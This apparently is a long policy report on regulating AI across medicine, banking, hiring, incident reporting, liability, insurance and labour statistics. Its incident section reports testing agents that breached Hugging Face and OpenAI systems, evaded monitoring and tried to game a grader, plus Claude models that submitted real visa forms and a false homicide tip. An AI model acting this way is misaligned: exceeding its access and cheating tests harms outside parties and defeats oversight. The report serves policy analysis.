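The most consequential question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch measures only one version of a product on one group of patients, that its cost can bankrupt a small company, and that monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. All of this is true, but Innolitics has a commercial interest because its clients would save money, and monitoring finds a dangerous error only after a patient has encountered it. The exchange seems reasonable in the poison ivy cream example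 and much less so in the chest pain example. Lenz adds that the FDA has previously said it could make this trade but has been reluctant to do so. A pilot called TEMPO now goes further by letting selected companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

The FDA also asks how a device maker should detect and respond to its supplier's model updates. One idea is a voluntary "master file", in which the model's developer would confidentially give the FDA information about training data, known failures in health care, and how it announces updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. The FDA had received more than 500 responses when RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported on them in *GenAI*.

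### Validating a model in a bank

Banks have used statistical models for decades to predict which borrowers will default or which payments look like money laundering. Their supervisors worry about model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the three US federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

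The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if a bank's poor control of its models makes the bank unsafe or leads it to break the law.

Under the guidance, a bank should normally validate a model before first using it. Validation has three parts. The validators first check whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. Then they compare its outputs with what actually happened. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 300 should default, and 450 defaults would clearly mean something is wrong. They also keep monitoring the model, because customers and the economy change. The validators need enough expertise, independence and influence to get a bad model changed, which the agencies call "effective challenge".

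All of this applies to models that a bank buys, although the vendor may not share its code or data. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design and development data. Even if the vendor explains very little, the bank can still check the model's predictions against actual loan defaults.

A footnote in the guidance, however, excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". These are the models that banks are least able to inspect. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that these tools are still subject to the general risk management expectations that apply to everything a bank does. The bank regulators plan to ask banks how they use AI before going further, but had not yet done so when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared in July.

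There are decent reasons for the exclusion. If the agencies had applied the guidance unchanged, they would have asked banks to do things that no bank can do. A bank can't examine the design of a frontier model in any depth. It also can't check a summary of a loan file against later outcomes, because the summary doesn't predict anything. Even a prediction takes time to check. A borrower who gets a loan in January may not default until the following year, and by then the developer may have retired the model.

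But the boundary is awkward because an excluded model can supply the inputs to a covered one. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' payslips and passes the income figure to an ordinary credit-scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model, even though a misread payslip can lead to the wrong loan decision. Since the guidance names the quality of a model's inputs as a source of risk, a conscientious validator would test the language model anyway, but a less careful one could cite the footnote as a reason not to.

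Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles in 2023 in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so a language model can fall within it. The principles apply in full to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These banks have to list and rank their models, have someone independent validate them, and name a senior manager who is accountable for managing model risk overall. If a bank can't validate a supplier's model properly, it is supposed to compensate, for instance by restricting what staff use the model for or adding a safety margin to its results.

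The British approach at least makes somebody accountable for a model that the bank can't inspect, but it doesn't give that person any more information about the model. Their realistic options are to test it on the bank's own cases, limit what it can do, and keep a way of working without it.

### Hiring and credit in the EU

Hiring has no equivalent of the FDA or a banking supervisor to review the tools. The EU's AI Act fills that gap with a legal category, high-risk systems, for AI in sensitive areas. One way a system can enter the category is through a list of uses, which includes sorting job applications, deciding on promotions and dismissals, judging a person's creditworthiness, and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The list also includes pricing life and health insurance, but not settling claims for damaged roofs, so it would not cover the tool in the storm case. The benefits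 office might need a lawyer to tell it whether a tool that drafts refusal letters counts as helping to decide who qualifies.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, who in this case sells the tool, and the deployer.

| | Provider of a tool for ranking applicants or scoring borrowers | Employer or lender that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage the risks, check the data for errors and bias, document the system, confirm that it complies, and register it | Employers tell workers and their representatives; lenders assess the effects on people's fundamental rights |
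| During use | Monitor performance and correct or withdraw a faulty system | Follow the instructions, give a competent person authority to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months |
| Towards the applicant | Design the system so that people can understand and override it | Tell her that the system is involved and, on request, explain its role in the decision |

Providers of hiring and credit systems assess their own compliance, with no outside examiner. Uduimoh and colleagues note that the Act names broad qualities to assess, such as accuracy and robustness, but leaves the content of the tests to others. A provider that substantially modifies a system must repeat the assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified at the start don't count as substantial modifications, which is close to the FDA's change plan.

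General-purpose models also fit these rules badly. Suppose a fifty-person company pastes job applications into an ordinary chatbot and asks it to rank them, although the developer never offered the chatbot as a hiring tool. Under the Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on all the duties in the middle column. A company that small can't document a frontier model's training data. To comply, it would have to buy a tool built for hiring or stop using AI to rank applicants. Quite possibly it will do neither, because nobody there has heard of the rule.

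### Sixteen months more

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but days earlier an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), one reason for the delay was trouble with the technical standards, which would tell companies how to show that their systems are accurate enough or their data good enough.

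The lack of standards is a fair reason for the delay. Without them, providers would have paid consultants to guess what a regulator might accept, and wrong guesses would have hurt small vendors more than large ones. The extra time also gives the EU a chance to remove duplication. The amendment reduces the number of AI Act duties for machinery, which has its own safety law, and requires the European Commission to ask for standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws. Applicants still have some legal protection during the delay. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions, and in 2023 the EU's highest court applied that restriction to a German credit agency's scores in cases where lenders rely heavily on them.

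Digital rights groups opposed the postponement. People whom a faulty tool rejects before December 2027 won't have the Act's right to an explanation, and few of them will find out that a tool was involved. Companies that prepared on time spent money that their slower competitors didn't have to spend. The transitional rule also encourages companies to launch early, because a system on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties unless someone substantially modifies it later. A vendor could launch in November 2027 and then avoid improving its product. But if the product runs on another company's model, that model will change regardless of what the vendor wants, and lawyers will have to decide whether a new model counts as a substantial modification. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

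The shortage of standards justifies only part of the delay. A provider may need a standard to know how to measure bias in its training data, but an employer can tell applicants that it uses AI, keep logs, and put a competent person in charge without one. The EU could have started those employer duties on time and postponed the others.

### Nigeria's compulsory systems

Nigeria's central bank requires banks and other institutions to install automated systems against money laundering, but it does not specify any test before purchase. Banks have eighteen months from March 2026, and other institutions have twenty-four. The central bank reported that 87.5% of Nigerian financial technology companies already use AI to detect fraud. A national AI strategy from September 2025 proposed an ethics commission, but the government had not set it up when Uduimoh and colleagues wrote.

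Copying the EU's list of high-risk uses wouldn't help Nigeria much, because the list includes credit scoring but excludes fraud detection, which Nigeria has made compulsory. Uduimoh and colleagues instead propose that the central bank add a report to its existing requirements, which would not require a new law. The report would contain three results: how often the system flags genuine Nigerian bank messages, how often it refuses to write fraudulent ones, and how both rates change when it is given instructions written for Nigeria. The country's technology agency would set the minimum tests, with stricter ones for fraud detection than for a simple customer service tool. The African Union could then spread the method, with each country adding its own banks and scams.

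This suits a regulator with few specialists, because the companies do the testing and the regulator compares three numbers. In the trial, those numbers revealed large differences between systems. Qwen 2.5 7B missed every scam without special instructions, while Grok 3 Mini, with the Nigerian instructions, missed only 3.4% and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the genuine messages. But the test had only 66 genuine messages, so 9.1% is six mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 18%. A central bank that set the limit for wrongly flagged messages at 10% couldn't tell from this test whether the model met it. The test messages are also all in English, although Nigerian fraudsters write in Pidgin as well.

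A larger test would fix both problems fairly cheaply. Nigeria would find it harder to influence the supplier. Its central bank can fine a Nigerian lender but has no obvious way to make an American or Chinese developer explain a change to its model.

### Sector regulators or a single AI regulator

The best argument for sector regulators is that they understand the harm an error can cause. A banking supervisor understands a default rate, and the FDA has people who know what happens to a patient who takes too much insulin. These regulators also have powers that took decades to build. The FDA can keep a device off the market, and bank examiners can inspect a bank's files on site. A new AI agency would have to hire experts away from these regulators or do without them. The EU's AI law covers all sectors, but existing financial supervisors generally enforce it at banks.

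Sector regulators leave gaps, however, because each one works from its own legal definitions. General-purpose chatbots give medical advice outside the FDA's remit, and the model risk guidance for American banks doesn't cover language models. In most countries, nobody reviews employers' hiring software. Regulators can also overlap. American states license doctors, while the FDA clears devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that legal experts question the FDA's authority over software that does a doctor's work and fear confusion between regulators.

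A single regulator would still leave some odd boundaries. Under this summer's amendment, the EU's AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The AI Office would therefore supervise a hiring tool that Google built on Gemini and sold, while a national authority would supervise a similar tool sold by a small vendor and built on the same model. The AI Office's staff, already too small for its work on frontier models, would also have to supervise hiring tools.

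Dependence on a few suppliers is the strongest reason for having some central body. Suppose ten banks each face a 5% chance a year that a bad model update spoils their lending decisions. On average, one bank gets into trouble every two years, whether or not they share a supplier. But the chance that all ten get into trouble in the same year is 5% if they share one supplier, compared with about one in ten trillion (0.05 to the power of 10) if they have ten unrelated suppliers. Each bank's own validation would look the same in both cases, so a supervisor who read all ten files could still miss the difference. If hospitals and employers also use the same model, no single sector regulator sees the whole problem.

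Since January 2025, Britain's financial regulators have been able to set rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. These rules could apply to an AI developer, but only to address the effect its failure would have on the financial system.

It seems best to leave decisions about uses with the sector regulators and have a central body examine the model itself and tell all of them when it changes, since they do both jobs badly. The EU's AI Office already collects much of the necessary information from developers, though it would need permission to share trade secrets with dozens of other authorities. In the United States, the FDA's master file could do some of this for medicine, but it would be voluntary, and a developer that earns little from hospitals has little reason to submit one. The file would also be confidential, so a bank examiner couldn't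 use it to learn that the model behind a lender's payslip reader had changed.

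## Watching systems in use, reporting incidents and assigning liability

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence about how an AI system behaves, and what it causes, once people use it. For example, a bank examiner who is never told that a model has changed may still notice odd loan decisions that result from misread payslips. Much of this evidence already exists, but several organisations each hold part of it and have reasons not to share it.

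### Who holds the evidence

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the evidence into three kinds. Usage data covers how much people use a model, in which industries and regions, and which products run on it. The company that hosts the model, usually the developer or a cloud provider, has this data. Application data covers what people do with a particular product, such as what they ask it and which tools it can use. The vendor holds most of that. Records of incidents and harm include complaints, medical files, court papers and reports of near misses. They are scattered among hospitals, regulators, employers and people like the homeowner, who may not know that AI was involved.

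Suppose that each of the thirty insurers using the storm claims tool gets two complaints about underpaid roofs in December. An insurer could easily put two complaints down to bad luck, but an investigator who compares all sixty with the vendor's record of model versions finds that nearly all of them date from after the November update. The investigator also needs to know how many claims the tool handled. If complaints triple while use doubles, the complaint rate has risen by half, but if use quadruples, the rate has fallen by a quarter.

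Privacy is one obstacle to sharing conversations. People tell chatbots about their symptoms and family quarrels, and vendors expect the company hosting the model to keep their customers' data confidential. Researchers can ask volunteers to donate conversations, or use software that counts topics without showing anyone the text. Such counts can show how many people asked about chest pain, but finding out whether the advice hurt one of them requires linking that person's conversation to their medical record, which is much more intrusive.

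Companies also worry about competitors, because a list of the industries where AI use is growing fastest would help a rival's sales team as well as a regulator. Stein and colleagues point out that statistics offices already handle this kind of problem. Britain's office, for example, receives combined figures from payment companies and can legally compel businesses to answer surveys.

Developers of open models may have no data to share, because people can run the models on their own machines. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer would have logs of such a worm, so Matias and Zhang want incident reporting that is independent of developers.

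Even organisations that want to monitor their systems have few settled methods for doing so. The Commerce Department's testing centre held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on these workshops to list problems, including poor sharing of incident data. Participants repeatedly asked for more guidance.

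### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

The best-documented incident of 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing models before release. The models had weaker safeguards than the ones customers get, and were attempting ExploitGym, a set of very hard hacking problems. The chronology below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
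|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left messages for one another on a shared internal service; one reached the internet without permission | A team noticed some of this in late May |
| 4 to 8 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff opened an incident, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, without understanding the messages |
| 8 to 12 July | Regained internet access, started messaging again and broke into Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI's monitoring did not catch it |
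| 16 July | Were by now also attacking OpenAI's internal networks | Hugging Face announced a breach |
| 19 to 21 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert went off on the 19th; OpenAI connected the two break-ins on the 20th and disclosed its role on the 21st |
| 26 August | | OpenAI published a full technical report |

The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their messages. Many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

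Some agents refused to take part. Another stopped because it doubted it had permission, then carried on when a fellow agent told it to go ahead. Vaid found similar behavior in experiments on teams of agents, though here nobody had planted the first cheat.

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had trouble investigating because the filters on commercial models couldn't distinguish its staff from attackers. It instead ran an open Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to reconstruct about 17,600 events. The company found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. Access to OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders would have been more useful in July, but OpenAI granted it later.

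OpenAI paused some of its training and isolated the model mainly responsible. It also now requires staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

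### Claude on real websites

Other disclosures soon followed OpenAI's. On 30 July, nine days later, Anthropic said its models had broken into three organisations' systems. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The review missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while gathering files for METR.

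*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. In all four, an outside partner had built the test, told the model it was in a simulation, and mistakenly left the test connected to the internet.

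A separate group of cases involved ordinary websites. In May and August, a Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't load, the model went to the State Department's real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them.

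On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but not submitting forms.

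Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Officers then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not passed on. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (police statement in Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

Anthropic published these cases and several others on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). By then it had briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved. It described the real-world impact as minimal, which seems fair for the cases it found. But a spam filter, rather than any precaution by Anthropic, kept detectives from following up the tip.

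In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began changing its training so that Claude is more likely to stop when it can't finish a task. At the end of August, the company had already described a program that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). The program checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, so it might not stop a model from submitting a form on a site it is allowed to visit.

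### What a reporting duty would have changed

A legal deadline would not have made OpenAI disclose the Hugging Face break-in much sooner. The company announced its role two days after the alert, within the EU's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. It also notified the EU authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that EU law required this incident to be reported but may not cover future ones. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian officials said the incident fell below their state's threshold.

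In late May, one team saw agents reach the internet without permission, but the managers who handled the July outage didn't know what that meant. If the law had required OpenAI to report near misses, somebody senior would have had to decide in May whether this was one. That person might have decided wrongly, but would at least have read about the problem six weeks before the break-in.

A rule requiring developers to report near misses has to be narrow. If it covered everything their software flags, a single search like Anthropic's would produce 9.2 million reports. A workable rule might cover any case in which a model reaches an outside system without authorisation, whether or not it does damage.

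The Philadelphia tip calls for different rules, because reporting deadlines normally run from the day a company discovers an incident and don't cover the weeks before anyone looks. A duty to monitor agents on live websites would help companies discover incidents sooner, and a duty to notify the affected party promptly would help after that. European data protection law already requires organizations to notify people promptly when a leak of their data puts them at high risk.

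The White House responded to the Anthropic report the day it came out, when its new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that at the end of November companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. Developers can't easily follow an instruction to disclose incidents immediately if nobody has defined what counts as an incident.

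### Plane crashes and side effects

Two older reporting systems are useful comparisons.

| | Aircraft accidents in the US | Medicines in the US | Frontier models in the EU and California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death, serious injury or major damage, plus a list of dangerous failures | Serious harm to a patient after taking the drug, even if the cause is unclear | EU: serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, serious security breaches. California: mainly death, injury and catastrophic harm |
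| Deadline for the company | Immediately | 15 days if the reaction is serious and unexpected | Between 2 and 15 days in most cases |
| Who investigates | An independent federal board | The manufacturer, then the FDA | The developer; the regulator can ask questions |
| What the public sees | The evidence and a final report | A searchable database without patients' names | No automatic publication in the EU; anonymised yearly summaries in California |

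The US National Transportation Safety Board doesn't regulate airlines or fine them, and lawyers can't use its final reports as evidence in damages suits. Airlines and manufacturers therefore risk less by being frank with investigators. NASA runs a separate reporting system for near misses. A pilot who reports an accidental violation to it within ten days normally avoids a penalty, as long as the violation wasn't a crime and didn't cause an accident.

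Stein and colleagues cite evidence that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. They also note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action.

The aviation model suits break-ins by AI agents because these are serious, still fairly rare, and leave detailed logs. Investigators can also rerun the AI system, whereas crash investigators can't repeat the flight. After July, OpenAI reran ExploitGym and found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software than with the original test setup.

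The medicines model is better for errors like the one in the storm claim. One underpaid roof claim doesn't prove that the system is at fault, just as one patient's heart attack doesn't prove that a drug caused it. Regulators need many reports, including doubtful ones, and need to compare them with figures on how much the system is used.

Neither the EU nor California requires an independent investigation, but there has been at least one good voluntary example. After the British institute's cyber tests went wrong in July, the institute and Anthropic each studied what Mythos 5 had done and published their findings together in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs.

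Small organisations have been open about incidents too. In October, Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, and the agents started probing the live website of the research group Epoch AI. Both organisations published accounts, though no regulator had asked them to. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each was honest because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, but this incentive exists only when the victim notices the intrusion and has a reason to talk about it. Anthropic, for example, withheld the names of the organisations in its October report partly because they asked it to.

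Companies may also keep incidents quiet because a report can be used as evidence against them in a lawsuit. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes the task force's proposal that agencies limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This resembles the protection for pilots, but limiting regulators' penalties would not by itself stop victims from suing.

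### Who pays under contract and negligence law

The homeowner in the storm case has the simplest claim. Her insurer owes her the money under her policy, so she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or even that AI was involved. The insurer can try to recover its loss from the vendor, and the vendor from the developer, but their contracts will probably stop them from recovering much. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the insurer owes 200 homeowners $8,000 each, a total of $1.6 million, and it paid the vendor $60,000 last year, it may recover only that $60,000.

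Courts and tribunals have mostly been unsympathetic to organisations that blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Users are also responsible for the work they do with AI. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up.

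Suppliers can also face legal claims. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed against Workday, whose software screens applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

Someone with no contract usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. An American judge, Learned Hand, gave a famous test in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

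*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that retesting a claims tool after an update costs $2,000, and that a bad update would underpay five homeowners by $8,000 each before anyone noticed. *L* is then $40,000. If one update in ten is bad, the expected loss is $4,000, and it is careless to skip the test. If one in fifty is bad, the expected loss is only $800, and skipping it is reasonable. The parties would argue mostly about *P*, which nobody has measured.

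Hugging Face could make a strong negligence case if it sued. OpenAI ran capable hacking models with reduced safeguards, and one of its teams had seen warning signs in May. OpenAI could reply that the agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, and that few people had foreseen such an incident. The second argument won't help the next developer, because the July incident is now widely known in the industry. Criminal law fits poorly because hacking offences generally require a person who meant to break in.

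### When software counts as a product

Product liability is stricter because an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but often not that the manufacturer was careless. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. The parents of a 16-year-old boy made similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in part that he had broken its terms of use.

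The EU has settled the question by statute. A directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and can make manufacturers liable for defects that come from later updates under their control. A judge can presume a defect if the technology is so complicated that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove one. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so a European homeowner still couldn't use it to recover a missing insurance payment.

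### The consumer regulator and the Public Citizen suit

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an injured customer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

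The FTC is using its old power over unfair or deceptive practices. This could matter because companies have made so many public promises about safety. A developer that advertises a safeguard and then doesn't run it may have deceived its customers, even if no AI law requires the safeguard. This gives companies an obvious reason to promise less, as does California's law on safety frameworks. Anthropic has warned investors that the probe could be expensive and change how it designs its models.

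On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders as saying that the technology could threaten humanity.

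The suit will probably struggle. Private plaintiffs under that law normally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and a catastrophe that hasn't happened hasn't caused any such loss. A judge may also feel that stopping an industry is a job for legislators. Even so, the suit could force companies to hand over internal documents if it survives long enough. It also gives executives a reason to say less about risks in public, which would be bad for everyone else.

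### What insurers will and won't cover

Businesses buy insurance against being sued, and most older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI claims by default. Insurers call this silent cover, and it worries them because they never charged for it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader one for any use of AI. A company that renews its policy without reading the new wording may unknowingly lose cover for a tool it uses every day.

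Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that covers losses when a system performs worse than expected, and it tests each system before insuring it. The cover suits errors that are fairly common and easy to measure, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong price.

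Rare losses are much harder to price. Suppose a policy pays $50 million if an agent causes a disaster. The expected yearly cost is $500,000 if the probability of a disaster is 1% a year, but only $5,000 if it is 0.01%. An insurer that has watched 300 companies for a year without a disaster can rule out only probabilities above about 1%, by the rule of three. Its data are compatible with both prices, and the models will have changed before it can collect more.

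Losses are harder to insure when they happen together. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million, so it needs to hold roughly that much. If instead all the customers use the same model and a bad update hits them all at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

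The insurer therefore needs $1 billion available. If investors want 8% a year on that money, the insurer has to pay them $80 million annually, compared with $1.6 million when losses are independent. The premium has to be around $90,000 per customer instead of $12,000, although each customer's own risk is the same. Most customers would refuse to pay that, so insurers set low limits or exclude the risk. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but could not absorb thousands of losses caused by a single mistake.

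### When insurance makes companies more careful

Neely is optimistic about insurers. They funded Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships, and Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical devices in 1894, long before governments properly regulated ships or electrical devices. Something similar could work for the claims tool. If an insurer takes $4,000 off the premium of any customer that retests after each update, and a year of retesting costs $3,000, the customer saves $1,000 by retesting. The insurer has to be able to check that the tests happened, and the customer should pay the first part of any loss so that it still has a financial reason to prevent one.

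But ships sank and buildings burned often enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked, and they have no such record for escaped models. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge both about the same, and the careless one then has less reason to improve than if it had no insurance. Competition can also push insurers to drop awkward questions from their application forms. Errors that nobody traces to AI never become claims, so they don't affect premiums.

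The largest losses would exceed what any developer could pay. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that even if it causes $5 trillion of damage, so neither lawsuits nor insurance premiums will make it take the difference into account. American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by making operators buy $500 million of private cover for each site and then contribute to a shared pool after a major accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. A similar pool for frontier developers would give Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to care about each other's test environments, but victims or the government would still bear losses above the cap.

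## Measuring what AI does to output and jobs

If many graduates can't find work because AI models now do the junior tasks, the evidence will be in economic statistics, since those graduates have nobody to sue and no insurer records a loss. These statistics are much harder to interpret than the logs of a break-in.

Measuring these effects is difficult partly because people mix up four quantities: what models can do in tests, how many firms use them, how much more those firms produce, and what happens to employment and pay. In the benefits office, for example, a model might pass every test on letters before the office buys it. Once three employees use it, the office counts as an adopter in most surveys. Its output rises only if it sends more correct letters per hour of work, and even then the manager may use the spare hours to clear a backlog and keep all her staff.

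The latest figures also come from different months. The best test score is from November 2026 and the best adoption survey was published in September, while the data on programmers and employment end between April and August. No employment data yet cover a period when firms could use the models that now lead the tests.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test closest to paid work. It uses 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, each with the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, games and audio editing. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

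An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three people then compare the two results and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects. Agents often submitted incomplete work, such as an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

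Anthropic sells the model whose score it published. Scale AI, which built the index with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sells data and testing services to AI developers. Neither company's financial interest is a strong reason to doubt a rise from six projects to 99. With 240 projects, the margin of error is only about six percentage points either way.

 

The judges spent about 11 minutes on each piece of work in 2025. That is long enough to notice an empty file, but a subtle mistake in a set of engineering drawings could take far longer to find. Mazeika and colleagues expected judges to disagree more as the work got better.

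The index leaves out work that involves dealing with a client (such as tutoring), working in a team (such as project management), physical labour, and anything whose results take weeks to appear. It also leaves out back-end programming, because the judges couldn't easily inspect it on their screens. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Every project counts equally regardless of price, and the projects Manus completed were worth only 1.2% of the total value.

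The 41.3% figure isn't the share of remote jobs that AI could take over, because most employees spend part of their time working out what the brief should be, and the index gives the AI a finished brief. A client who can't tell which 41% of the results are good also has to check all of them.

### How many firms use AI

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported in September that more than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers in the bank's region were using AI, up from 40% and 26% a year earlier. Most of these firms had invested modestly, and use tended to be concentrated among a small share of their workers. The bank doesn't sell AI, but its survey covers only one region and relies on what firms report.

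Estimates of AI use depend heavily on what a survey asks and whom it counts, so very different figures can all be right. In autumn 2025, the US Census Bureau's national survey found that only about 10% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. It counted a two-person shop the same as a large company. Surveys of individuals give much higher figures. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) cites one in which more than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2025.

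Developers have better information about what people use models for. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task and estimates whether the user is handing the task over or working on it with the model. But the index covers only Claude and relies on Claude to sort the conversations. Anthropic also decides what to publish, and it benefits if businesses think their competitors are adopting AI. Several of the employment studies still use the index because no public agency has anything like it.

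### From faster tasks to national output

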